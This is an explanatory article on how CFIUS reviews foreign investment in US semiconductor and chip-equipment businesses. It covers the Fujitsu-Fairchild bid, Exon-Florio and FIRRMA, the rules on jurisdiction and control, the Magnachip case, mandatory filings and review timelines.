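# CFIUS review of foreign investment in semiconductor and chip-equipment companies

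## What CFIUS is and why chip companies matter to it

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is an interagency US government body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller investments in them, for risks to national security. Its powers come from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Since the 1980s, it has reviewed deals involving companies that design semiconductors (chips), manufacture them or build the machines that make them. One such deal, a Japanese bid for a Californian chip maker, did much to persuade Congress that the President needed the power to block foreign takeovers.

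The Committee has nine voting members: the Secretary of the Treasury, who chairs it, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the head of the White House science and technology office. The Labor Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence belong to the Committee but have no vote, five White House offices observe, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming. Some of these agencies promote trade and investment, while others defend the country or enforce its laws. *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006), from the Institute for International Economics, described the tension between these missions as deliberate, a way to get more careful judgments.

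The Committee can clear a deal, clear it on binding conditions (a mitigation agreement) or refer it to the President. It can also suspend a deal while reviewing it, as the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady explains in *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Case Tests Presidential Power to Block Foreign Investment*. Only the President can prohibit a deal or force a buyer to sell what it has already bought, and he must first find credible evidence of a threat that other laws cannot adequately address. He has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Presidents rarely use these powers. The Congressional Research Service, in *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), counted 11 prohibitions up to April 2026, four of them involving semiconductor companies.

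Most cases are handled well below that level. In 2025 the Committee handled 347 filings, made up of 207 notices (full filings) and 140 declarations (short forms that it must answer within 30 days). According to its annual report for that year, CFIUS classified 17 of the notices under "semiconductor and other electronic component manufacturing", more than under any other industry group except computer systems design. That count is a rough guide at best. It was 16 in 2023 and only 4 in 2024, it includes the same deal twice when the parties withdraw and refile, and it leaves out most makers of chip equipment, which fall under industrial machinery.

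### Fujitsu, Fairchild and the missing power to block

President Gerald Ford created the Committee by executive order on May 7, 1975. After the Arab oil embargo, Americans worried that oil exporters would use their new cash to buy up U.S. companies. Ford's order, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), gave representatives of six offices, chaired by the Treasury, the job of monitoring foreign investment, analyzing trends and reviewing investments with "major implications for United States national interests". They could make recommendations to the National Security Council and the Economic Policy Board, but they could not stop a sale.

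For a decade this hardly mattered, because the Committee never opposed an investment. Then, on October 23, 1986, the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu announced that it was buying Fairchild Semiconductor. Silicon Valley grew partly out of Fairchild. Robert Noyce had developed the first practical integrated circuit there, and former employees had founded Intel and AMD. By 1986 Fairchild was struggling and already foreign-owned. Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services firm, had bought it in 1979 without opposition from Washington. Fairchild's head, Donald Brooks, feared that Schlumberger would break up or close the company, and approached Fujitsu himself.

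*The Fairchild Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reconstructs the fight that followed, much of which was about trade. Japanese companies' share of the market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, had risen from 5 to 90 percent in four years, and American rivals accused them of selling below cost. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige objected to letting companies that had damaged an industry buy its weakened members.

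The security case was weaker. Defense contractors accounted for 35 to 45 percent of Fairchild's sales, but none depended on it as the only source of a technology, and the company had no direct role in classified projects. One administration official called the security issue a red herring.

The opponents' best argument concerned supercomputers. Cray Research of Minneapolis, then the leading maker, bought a fast type of chip called emitter-coupled logic from both Fujitsu and Fairchild. A merger would have ended the competition between these two suppliers and strengthened Fujitsu, which also built supercomputers. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, relied on Cray machines and worried that Fujitsu would withhold the chips or keep later advances to itself. A related fear was that Fujitsu would use Fairchild's sales network to push its own supercomputers into the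 American market, but industry experts thought this far-fetched because that network sold $15 chips.

CFIUS members could not agree on the sale. The Commerce Department and the Trade Representative's office wanted to stop it, while the Treasury, the State Department and the White House economists defended the policy of welcoming foreign investment. Pentagon officials were split. Stephen Bryen, a deputy under secretary, made the Cray argument, and Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary, replied that Fujitsu would bring a failing company new technology that the US military could then use. After a last meeting on February 19, 1987, the chairman sent the case to the Cabinet with no recommendation.

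The government had no good legal tool to block the sale. Pentagon lawyers spent several days looking for grounds and found none that applied outside extreme cases. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act let the President intervene, but only after he declared a national emergency. One senator thought using it would be "virtually the equivalent of a declaration of hostilities" against the buyer's home government, according to the Institute for International Economics. Opponents instead tried to delay the sale by feeding objections into the Justice Department's antitrust review. One of them later admitted doubting that the deal had ever raised an antitrust problem.

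In March 1987 Baldrige criticized the sale to reporters, and five days later Fujitsu dropped its bid. National Semiconductor, an American rival, then bought Fairchild for $122 million. Fujitsu had offered an estimated $200 million for 80 percent of the company, the Los Angeles Times reported in *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*. That offer valued all of Fairchild at about $250 million, so National bought its competitor for roughly half the price Fairchild's owner could have received. It is harder to say whether national security benefited, because nobody ever tested the claim that Fujitsu would have cut off Cray's supply of chips.

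### Section 721 from 1988 to 2018

Senator James Exon of Nebraska and Representative James Florio of New Jersey set out to give the President legal power to do what Baldrige had done through publicity. They were responding both to Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild and to the British financier Sir James Goldsmith's attempt to take over the tire maker Goodyear, but the Fairchild bid had more influence. Florio recalled a fear that the military would one day depend on the goodwill of Japanese chip makers, The New York Sun reported in *Provision in the Heart of Port Case Was Designed for Japanese Threat*. Abdelhady traces the origin of Section 721 to the opposition to Fujitsu.

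Exon's first bill went much further than the law Congress passed. It covered threats to "essential commerce" as well as to national security, told the President to weigh effects such as unemployment, reached joint ventures and licensing agreements, and put the Secretary of Commerce in charge. Baldrige, who had just driven Fujitsu away, told senators that the bill was far too broad and would frighten off investors. President Reagan threatened to veto the entire trade bill that contained it. Congress removed the economic tests and the coverage of joint ventures and licensing, and in August 1988 enacted the rest as the Exon-Florio amendment, which added Section 721 to the Defense Production Act. The amendment allowed the President, for the first time, to prohibit a foreign takeover on national security grounds without declaring an emergency. Reagan delegated the reviews to CFIUS.

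The amendment left "national security" undefined, and CFIUS chose not to define it in its regulations, saying that a definition might limit the President's discretion. Members of Congress have since tried several times, without success, to add economic security to the test. The boundary between national and economic security matters more for chips than for most industries because arguments about military supply are hard to separate from arguments about industrial leadership, as they were in the Fairchild case.

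The next overhaul followed a dispute over ports, not semiconductors. In 2006 DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, abandoned its takeover of operations at six US ports after an outcry in Congress, although CFIUS had cleared the deal. Congress then passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which put CFIUS into statute, where before it had rested on executive orders, and made clear that national security includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. President George W. Bush's *Executive Order 13456* (2008) amended Ford's order to match the act.

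By 2018 Congress had turned its attention to China, particularly to investors directed or funded by the government. That year's Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended CFIUS's authority beyond takeovers to some purchases of land near sensitive sites and some minority stakes in a "TID U.S. business", meaning one that deals in critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. FIRRMA also made certain filings compulsory. The coverage of minority stakes was the larger change for a chip start-up raising money abroad, because an investment of a few percent that came with a board seat could now be subject to CFIUS review.

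### How companies make chips, and where AI chips fit

A chip begins as a plan for connecting what may be billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Many chip design companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, own no factories. Their engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the circuits and check them for errors before manufacturing. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, are leading suppliers of this software.

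A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, in hundreds of steps. Machines deposit a film on the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, clean the wafer and start again. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips for the companies that design them. Intel and Samsung make chips both to their own designs and for customers.

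The machines come from a separate, fairly concentrated industry. Its major companies are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, while many smaller firms make a single kind of tool or component. Other suppliers provide the wafers, very pure gases and light-sensitive coatings. In the final stage, packaging, a plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, adds external electrical connections, seals the chips and tests them.

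Making AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, involves every stage of this chain. Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, and TSMC fabricates them, mostly in Taiwan. The processor needs fast memory, stacked in layers and mounted beside it, so advanced packaging and a handful of memory makers matter about as much as the fab does. A shortage or a change of ownership at a small supplier can therefore affect a product even if its maker has never bought from that supplier directly.

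CFIUS can review only part of the chip supply chain because its authority covers businesses operating in the United States. That gives it plenty to review in design, design software and equipment, but less in leading-edge fabrication. It has reviewed deals for chip designers, chip fabricators and makers of manufacturing equipment, and its stated reason for all three is that a wide range of military and other security systems depend on semiconductors. It also looks for investors who make several purchases along one supply chain, a pattern it could miss if it reviewed each deal in isolation.

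### What a buyer gets that a customer does not

Anyone who buys a chip can cut it open and photograph the circuits. The photographs show little about the temperatures, gas mixtures and order of steps used to make it, the failed attempts, or the adjustments that raised the share of working chips on each wafer. Companies keep this know-how secret, often without patenting it. A company's owner can ask for it, and Congress recognized in FIRRMA that a minority investor might get access to it too. Section 721, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers certain investments that give access to nonpublic information necessary to design, fabricate, test or produce critical technologies, "including processes, techniques, or methods".

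Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and a buyer acquires the team along with the files. The buyer can set the engineers' priorities and have them train colleagues at the parent company. The engineers may resign, and a foreign rival can also recruit engineers one at a time without buying anything, but buying the company brings over a working group intact, with its equipment and records.

Patents are public, so any competitor can read them. A buyer gains the right to license the inventions, refuse licenses and sue for infringement. These rights may matter more to American competitors than to the Pentagon.

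Ownership also brings control over supply. The owner decides whether to fill an order, whether to keep an old product line running for a few military buyers, and whether to move the factory. This was the worry about Cray in 1987, and it requires no theft or leak. The order book can also show which contractors are buying a part, in what quantities and to what specification. A foreign intelligence service might use that information to work out something about the system the part goes into.

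The conditions CFIUS attaches to deals closely match these concerns. The terms it lists for 2025, across all industries, include limits on transferring intellectual property and trade secrets, restrictions on communication between the American business and its investor, rules for handling government contracts, requirements to keep certain facilities in the United States, and assurances of continued supply to the government for a set period.

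All of them concern what an owner might do later, which is the difficult part to judge. In 1990 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the young review system and found that the Committee had enough information about the deals themselves. But it was unsure how an investment would change the flow of technology, whether the Defense Department and its contractors would keep getting their supplies, and whether reliable alternative suppliers existed.

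## Deciding whether CFIUS has jurisdiction

CFIUS can review a purchase of shares if the buyer is a foreign person, the target is a US business, and the deal could give the buyer either control or, in a sensitive business, certain lesser rights. Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines these terms. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) rewrote that part to carry out FIRRMA and added dozens of short hypothetical examples. There is no minimum deal size, because the Treasury refused commenters' requests for one so that it could look at the facts of each transaction.

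### Foreign buyers and US businesses

Foreign citizens, foreign governments and foreign companies are foreign persons, and so is any company that one of them controls or could control. A company counts as foreign if it was formed under foreign law and either has its principal place of business abroad or trades mainly on foreign stock exchanges. It does not count as foreign if it shows that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity, but it is still a foreign person if a foreign investor controls it.

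A foreign company cannot avoid CFIUS jurisdiction by making the purchase through an American subsidiary, because the subsidiary of a foreign parent is itself a foreign person. The subsidiary can also be a US business when someone else wants to buy it, so CFIUS can review a sale from one foreign owner to another, such as Schlumberger's planned sale of Fairchild to Fujitsu.

A US business is "any entity", regardless of who controls it, that is "engaged in interstate commerce in the United States". An entity can be a branch, a division, or a set of assets operated as a business in a particular place. Exporting to the United States is not enough. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreign company with no assets or staff in the country is not a US business, even though it licenses technology to an American firm and gives American customers technical support from abroad.

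Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.226 U.S. business* (2012), a company used to count as a US business "only to the extent of its activities in interstate commerce". The Treasury dropped that limit in 2020 to match FIRRMA's wording and declined commenters' requests to restore it, but said that how much business a company does in the United States would still matter when CFIUS judged the risk. The law firm Proskauer, in *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA*, read the Treasury's commentary as reassurance that the change was not meant to extend CFIUS's reach abroad. The Magnachip case put that reassurance in doubt a year later.

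### Control has no fixed percentage

Control means the power to decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not the investor uses it. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online text of the regulations (eCFR), lists matters such as selling the main assets, closing or moving a factory or laboratory, entering or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers. It also lists setting the rules for handling proprietary technical information, and hiring or dismissing employees with access to sensitive technology. An investor with a small stake can get these powers by contract, and then the size of its stake hardly matters.

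Some protections that minority shareholders commonly negotiate do not amount to control on their own. For example, an investor can have the right to veto a sale of substantially all the company's assets, block contracts between the company and its majority owners, or buy more shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS decides case by case whether protections not listed in the regulations amount to control.

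The following examples come from the Treasury Department. Each assumes that there are no other relevant facts.

| Foreign investor's stake | What comes with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Nothing; a passive purchase on the open market | No control |
| 7% | Right to terminate significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including dismissal of senior executives | Control |
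| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No control |
| 20% | Two standard protections and an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No control |
| 50% | A promise not to use voting or other rights for 10 years | Control |

The 50 percent investor has control despite promising not to use its power for 10 years, because it will still have that power afterward. Several foreign shareholders can also control a company jointly. Five shareholders with 10 percent of the votes each have control if they financed the investment together and vote as a bloc, but not if they have no arrangement to act together.

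Commenters told the Treasury that this standard was too low and would discourage investment. The Treasury kept it, noting that Congress had not instructed it to narrow the standard. A fixed threshold would have given investors more certainty, but a buyer could easily have avoided it by staying just below the threshold and gaining influence by contract.

### Minority rights in a sensitive business

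An investment that doesn't give the investor control can still be a "covered investment" if the target is a TID U.S. business. Chip companies usually fall into that category because of their work with critical technologies, which include military items on the US Munitions List, many items on the Commerce Department's export control list, and emerging or foundational technologies that the department controls under a 2018 law. A company qualifies if it designs, develops, tests or makes even one such item. It also qualifies if it stopped production six months ago but kept the equipment and know-how. A company that buys a controlled component and only checks that it fits into a larger product does not qualify.

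The investment must then give the foreign investor at least one of three things:

- access to material nonpublic technical information held by the business
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or certain critical infrastructure

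The size of the stake does not matter. An investor with 4 percent of a maker of critical technology comes under review if it may send an observer to board meetings or if the company must consult it about licensing the technology to others. Access to technical information counts as soon as the investor has the right to it, even if the investor never uses that right. Technical information does not include financial results or a notice that the company has finished a prototype, as long as the notice gives no technical details.

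The 13 percent investor in the table has a board seat, so these rules would cover its investment if the company were a TID U.S. business. An existing shareholder's investment can also become subject to review without the purchase of more shares, for instance if the company later gives the shareholder the right to appoint a director.

### Passive investors, fund partners and allied investors

A foreign investor with 10 percent or less of the votes does not have control if it holds the shares "solely for the purpose of passive investment". It must have no plan to exercise control, none of the three minority rights just listed, and no purpose other than a passive one. An investor with a board seat loses the exemption. A stake of 10 percent or less is therefore not exempt because of its size alone.

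Chip start-ups often raise money from venture funds, which may have foreign investors called limited partners. The eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows such a partner to sit on a fund's advisory committee without making the fund's stake in a start-up a covered investment. The fund must have an American general partner with exclusive management authority. The foreign partner cannot control investment decisions, dismiss the general partner on its own or set its pay, and it cannot receive the start-up's nonpublic technical information or any of the other minority rights. Control again depends on decision-making power rather than the size of the stake. In one example, two limited partners each hold 49 percent of a partnership, but only the general partner, with 2 percent, has control because it makes all the decisions.

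"Excepted investors" from certain allied states are exempt from the rules on minority investments. The Treasury began with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, citing their close ties to US intelligence and the US defense industry, and the Congressional Research Service now lists New Zealand as well. A company incorporated in one of these countries qualifies only if it runs its business from there or from the United States and at least three-quarters of its directors are Americans or nationals of excepted states. Similar tests apply to its large shareholders and its overall ownership. A company can lose the status if it violates a CFIUS agreement or US export controls.

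This exemption is of limited use in the chip industry. It does not apply to takeovers, so CFIUS can review a British company's purchase of an American chip designer. Japan (home to Tokyo Electron), the Netherlands (ASML), South Korea (Samsung) and Taiwan (TSMC) are not on the list of excepted states. Commenters proposed a separate category for trusted investors from other countries, but the Treasury rejected the idea because it wanted the exemption to depend on an investor's ties to an excepted state.

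### Assets, licenses, joint ventures and new plants

A buyer can acquire a US business by purchasing assets instead of shares, if the assets together make up a business. A warehouse sold with its staff, customer list, equipment and management software qualifies, but an empty warehouse does not. Proprietary software does not qualify on its own, but it does when sold with the seller's customer lists, trademarks and internet presence.

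A foreign company could probably buy used etching machines from a closed fab without coming under CFIUS. If it took over the production line along with the engineers, process records and customer relationships, it would be buying a US business, even if it planned to move everything abroad. A company that has shut down can still be a US business. The Treasury gives the example of a manufacturer that stopped work a year ago and is in bankruptcy, but still qualifies because its plant works, its technology is current and its key former employees are willing to return.

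Ordinary supply contracts and technology licenses are outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. In the Treasury Department's example, a foreign company contracts to buy the entire annual output of a maker of armored personnel carriers, or takes a license to build vehicles with the maker's technology. Neither is a covered transaction. When commenters asked about technology transfers, the Treasury pointed to the export control rules. This limit on jurisdiction has changed little since Congress set it in 1988.

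CFIUS has jurisdiction over a joint venture if one partner contributes a US business and a foreign partner could control that business through the venture. This is true wherever the venture is incorporated, and even if its factory is abroad. CFIUS does not have jurisdiction if the American partner contributes only land and equipment that do not amount to a business. It also normally has no jurisdiction over loans, unless the lender gets rights typical of a shareholder or is about to take over the business because of a default.

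A greenfield investment generally falls outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because nobody acquires an existing business. A foreign chip company can form a subsidiary, build a plant, hire workers and buy the technology it needs, although CFIUS may have separate authority over the land if the site is sensitive. But if American founders have already incorporated a start-up, hired staff and begun looking for money, a foreign investor who takes control of it is acquiring a US business, however new it is. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress argue Chinese investors can use greenfield investments to avoid CFIUS review.

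CFIUS can review any arrangement designed to evade Section 721. For example, a foreign company enters a covered transaction if it secretly gives an American citizen the money to buy a business on its behalf.

### Wise Road's bid for Magnachip

On March 25, 2021, Magnachip Semiconductor agreed to a takeover by an affiliate of Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The price was $1.4 billion in cash, according to Caixin's *Wise Road Drops $1.4 Billion Buyout of Magnachip* (2021). Magnachip made display and power chips. All its manufacturing was in South Korea, but the parent company was a Delaware corporation listed on the New York Stock Exchange, with its official head office in Luxembourg.

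Magnachip initially said it did not believe its deal with Wise Road needed any US regulatory approval. It later explained that it had no employees, tangible assets or computer systems in the United States, according to *Thoughts on CFIUS's Review of Wise Road-Magnachip* (2021) by the law firm Linklaters. The parties did not file with CFIUS.

Magnachip's *Form 8-K* (2021), a disclosure to shareholders, reports that on May 26 the Treasury emailed lawyers for Magnachip and its buyer on behalf of CFIUS to request a notice of their merger. The parties filed the notice on June 11. Four days later, CFIUS issued an interim order that barred them from completing the merger or transferring any Magnachip asset or subsidiary to the buyer. The order also barred Magnachip from moving its incorporation out of Delaware or leaving the New York Stock Exchange.

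On August 27 CFIUS told the parties by letter that it had identified national security risks and had found no conditions that would adequately reduce them, including those the parties had proposed. It expected to refer the case to the President unless new information changed its assessment. The letter, as Magnachip described it, did not specify the risks. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *CFIUS Is Preparing to Block China from Acquiring Magnachip Semiconductor Corporation*, guessed that Magnachip had technology with some military or security use that Chinese chip companies could not yet match.

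The parties withdrew their notice in September and refiled it to gain time for negotiation. On December 13, Magnachip and Wise Road announced that CFIUS had allowed them to withdraw it again and that they were ending the merger (Magnachip, 2021). The buyer agreed to pay a termination fee of $70.2 million. Magnachip also planned to withdraw its application to the South Korean government, which had been examining the deal under its own technology protection law.

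### Was there a US business to review?

CFIUS has not publicly explained why it considered Magnachip a US business. It may have relied on the company's Delaware incorporation and New York listing, which the interim order preserved during the review. Lawyers who studied the case found other possible links. Until recently, Magnachip had leased premises in California for administration, marketing and research. Linklaters noticed that Magnachip's investor relations contact still had a San Jose telephone number and that several of its staff listed the United States as their location on LinkedIn. The telephone number is weak evidence, because in the December announcement a number with a San Jose area code belongs to an outside consultant.

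The parties believed that such a small US presence did not give CFIUS jurisdiction, according to Clifford Chance's *Back to the Future* (2022), and the regulations lend that view some support. To count as a US business, a company must be engaged in commerce in the United States, and a Delaware charter shows only where it was formed. In one of the Treasury's examples, an American corporation sells a branch office located entirely outside the United States, and the branch is not a US business. Most of what Wise Road wanted to buy was also abroad.

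But Wise Road was buying the Delaware parent, not a Korean branch or subsidiary. In the Treasury's start-up example, incorporating and seeking financing both count as interstate commerce. Magnachip had done both, and its shares traded in New York. The match is imperfect because the start-up also had staff and an office. Still, where the Treasury's examples exclude a company from the definition for lack of American staff or offices, that company was formed under foreign law. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *CFIUS Decision on Magnachip Deal Shows Long Reach of CFIUS* (2022) that it would not be surprising if CFIUS had relied on the holding company alone.

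The California operation might have given CFIUS a stronger basis for jurisdiction. CFIUS could have treated people there as part of a continuing business if they were still working for Magnachip as contractors, or invoked its power over evasive arrangements if the company had closed the site to avoid a review. No public evidence establishes either condition, and Freshfields could not tell whether the closure had ordinary commercial reasons.

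CFIUS's claim to jurisdiction was therefore defensible, though Magnachip's connection to the United States was much weaker than in most acquisitions. The claim would have been harder to defend under the old definition, which covered a company only to the extent of its US commerce. Magnachip said it had almost none. *U.S. Blocks Chinese Deal for Magnachip* (Leopold, 2021) reported that observers described the interim order as a significant expansion of US jurisdiction. No court has ruled on the question, because the parties abandoned the deal.

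Freshfields points out that once CFIUS has jurisdiction, it can consider risks that arise mainly abroad. Its ability to address them depends on how the company's ownership is structured. An order against the sale of Magnachip's Delaware parent was enough to stop Wise Road from acquiring the company's Korean factories. But when a Chinese buyer tried to acquire the German equipment maker Aixtron in 2016, President Obama's order applied only to Aixtron's US operations.

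Magnachip's original statement may have been correct in a narrow sense. Linklaters suggests the company could have meant only that no rule required it to file before closing. CFIUS can review any deal within its jurisdiction, even if the parties did not have to file.

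## Deciding whether to file, and which filing to use

Most parties to a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction can choose whether to file, but parties to two kinds of investment in a TID U.S. business must file at least 30 days before closing. The first kind involves critical technology that the business would need US permission to export to the investor. The second involves an investor in which a foreign government has a large interest. The export rule is more important for chip companies because it can apply to a stake of any size. Based on the parties' own statements, CFIUS reports that 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory.

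### The two mandatory tests

The export test, in section 800.401 of the CFIUS regulations, has existed in its present form since October 2020. The parties must file if US law would require a license or similar authorization to send any critical technology the company designs, makes, tests or develops to the investor's principal place of business for the investor's own use. This applies even if they plan no exports, and regardless of whether the government would grant the license.

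The parties then repeat the export-license test for anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the investor's votes. If a general partner runs the investor, as in most venture funds, this covers only those who hold at least 25 percent of the general partner. They must usually ignore exceptions in the export rules that would let the company ship without a license, but CFIUS recognizes a few, including one for exports to close allies.

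The government test is met when a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in the TID U.S. business. For a fund, the 49 percent again refers to the state's interest in the general partner, so a sovereign wealth fund can supply most of a venture fund's money without triggering the test. CFIUS may waive the filing requirement if the investor shows that no government directs its investments and that it has cooperated with the Committee before. CFIUS granted no waivers in 2025.

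Excepted investors from allied states are exempt from mandatory filing, even for takeovers. Other investors who fail to make a mandatory filing face a maximum penalty of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Before December 2024 the fixed amount was $250,000. CFIUS formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing in 2025 but disclosed no new fines, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

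Start-ups that needed cash quickly used to let a foreign investor buy shares immediately and receive board or information rights after CFIUS finished its review. In 2023 CFIUS ended this practice for mandatory filings. The parties must now file at least 30 days before the investor receives any equity, even if its other rights come later.

### A 12 percent stake in an AI chip designer

Suppose a foreign fund agrees to pay $60 million for 12 percent of a California company that designs AI accelerators. The deal lets the fund send an observer to board meetings but does not give it control of the company. The most powerful accelerators are critical technology because the Commerce Department restricts their export on regional stability grounds, so the observer seat makes the purchase a covered investment.

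The government test does not apply because the fund is buying 12 percent, less than the required 25. This is true even if a foreign state owns the whole fund.

The export test depends on where the fund is based. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to send these chips, and the technology for developing them, to China. A year later it tightened the rule and extended it to several dozen more countries. It issued a worldwide license requirement in January 2025, but announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce has changed its chip controls often, so the following results hold only while the 2023 country list applies:

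| The fund's principal place of business | License needed for the accelerators? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No | No, unless another technology or a large owner of the fund changes the result |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes |

The Japanese result is the most likely to change. If the company designed a different chip that needs a license for almost every country, the parties would have to check whether that chip qualifies for the exception for close allies. If a Chinese company owned 30 percent of the fund's general partner, the parties would have to repeat the test for China and would have to file. A return to worldwide licensing could also make a filing mandatory.

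The Emirati and Chinese funds have the same duty to file, although CFIUS may judge the risks of their investments very differently. If either fund closed without filing, the maximum penalty would be $60 million, the value of the deal. Under the 30-day rule, the parties could lawfully close 30 days after filing, even with the review unfinished, unless CFIUS ordered them to stop. The President could still force the fund to sell later.

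All this applies only if the accelerator is powerful enough to fall under the export control. An early-stage company may not yet know how its final design will perform, which makes the classification harder. As Paul, Weiss points out, CFIUS will not say whether a filing is mandatory, and its staff's comments are not binding. It does encourage parties to consult it before filing, and it opened an online portal for this in July 2026.

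### Choosing a declaration, a notice or no filing

A declaration should generally be no longer than five pages, according to CFIUS. A notice requires much more, including annual reports, every side agreement connected with the deal, and personal information about the buyer's directors, officers and owners of 5 percent or more. Parties can use either form for a mandatory filing. The outcomes in this table come from CFIUS and cover 2022 to 2024:

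| | Declaration | Notice | Closing without filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Short form | Long form with many supporting documents | None |
| Government fee | None | Up to $300,000 | None |
| Time for CFIUS to respond | 30 days | 45 days, or up to 90 with an investigation | No wait |
| Time to answer CFIUS's questions | Two business days | Three business days | Does not apply |
| Outcomes | 70% cleared, 23% sent on to a notice, 7% without a conclusion | 95% cleared, including 13% with conditions; 5% abandoned | No decision |
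| Legal protection | Safe harbor if CFIUS clears the deal | Safe harbor if CFIUS clears the deal | None |

Under the schedule the Treasury adopted in 2020, the fee for a notice rises with the value of the deal, from $750 for a deal worth $500,000 to $300,000 for one worth $750 million. The fund paying $60 million for its 12 percent would owe $75,000. That is small compared with the investment, though the parties also have to pay lawyers to prepare the filing.

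Safe harbor is the main reason to file voluntarily. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the President will normally reopen it, though they can if the parties gave CFIUS materially false information or seriously breached a mitigation agreement. The protection covers only the deal CFIUS examined, so the fund would need to consider filing again if it later wanted to raise its 12 percent stake and take control.

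Parties who do not file have no such protection, and CFIUS can review their deal years after closing. That risk may be acceptable for the Japanese fund if filing is voluntary, the fund's ownership is simple and the chip company does no government work. But the law firm Covington wrote in August 2026 that it had seen many CFIUS inquiries over the previous year into unfiled deals by investors from allied and partner countries.

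CFIUS can also finish assessing a declaration without reaching a conclusion, as it did with 11 declarations in 2025. It then tells the parties that it cannot clear the deal based on the declaration alone and that they may file a notice. Parties who close at that point have met any duty to file, but they have no safe harbor, and CFIUS knows about their deal.

CFIUS cleared a smaller share of declarations in 2025 than in 2024, down from 78 percent to 66 percent. It cleared 92 of the 140 declarations filed in 2025 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It had cleared 91 in 2024, so the rate fell almost entirely because investors filed 24 more declarations. Covington suggests that investors from friendly countries were testing the new administration's promise of openness, and that the government shutdown also contributed.

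Whether a declaration saves time depends heavily on these odds. CFIUS uses nearly the whole 30 days, so a successful declaration is about 15 days faster than a notice cleared in its first 45 days. A declaration that ends in a request for a notice adds 30 days, plus the time to prepare the longer form. Counting only the days under review, success must be about twice as likely as failure for a declaration to be worth trying. The overall clearance rate in 2025 was almost exactly at that level. The lower cost of a declaration is another reason to try one, but a deal with any obvious complication probably has worse odds than average.

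Paul, Weiss recommends considering a notice from the start if timing is critical and the deal involves critical technology, foreign government ownership, an opaque ownership chain or US government contracts. The 12 percent investment involves critical technology whoever the investor is. Chip companies seem to reason similarly. From 2023 to 2025, CFIUS received 12 declarations and 37 notices in the industry group that includes semiconductors, though some of those notices were repeat filings for the same deal, which exaggerates the difference.

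The 95 percent clearance rate for notices covers all industries and investors, so it should not reassure the Chinese fund much. CFIUS does not publish clearance rates by the investor's country. Chinese investors seem to expect a full review, since they filed 33 notices and 5 declarations in 2025, while Japanese investors filed 23 notices and 18 declarations.

### The timetable for a full notice

Parties normally send CFIUS a draft notice before the formal one. In 2025 CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and 3.44 from submission to accept a formal notice. CFIUS has a legal deadline of 10 business days for each step, but only if the parties concede that their deal is a covered transaction. A company in Magnachip's position, with doubts about jurisdiction, might not want to concede that.

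The official count starts when CFIUS accepts the notice:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | CFIUS accepts the notice and begins its review |
| 45 | The review ends, and CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| 46 to 90 | CFIUS investigates and may negotiate conditions with the parties |
| 91 to 105 | CFIUS may use a single 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances |
| Up to 15 days after a referral | The President decides |

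If a stage ends on a weekend or public holiday, it continues to the next business day. CFIUS did not use the extension in 2022, then used it once in 2023, twice in 2024 and eight times in 2025. Covington links the 2025 jump to the shutdowns.

CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices filed in 2025. The median time was 45 days for cases that closed in the review stage and 91 days for those that closed in the investigation stage. The 91 days appear to include the review stage, because CFIUS says cases can run slightly past 90 days when a deadline falls on a weekend. An investigated case therefore typically takes all the time the law allows.

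Many cases take longer because the parties withdraw their notice and file again, which starts a new 45-day review. CFIUS must approve the withdrawal. In 2025 parties withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them during the investigation, and refiled 51. In most cases CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the conditions it proposed.

The published times are a poor guide for planning a difficult deal, because each refiling counts as a separate case. Two full rounds take 180 days. According to *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, some practitioners tell companies to allow five to six months.

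Parties cannot always predict whether they will need a second round of review. Covington reports that senior officials at some agencies have become more willing to challenge their staff's recommendations late in a case. This has led to requests to withdraw and refile in cases that had seemed close to approval.

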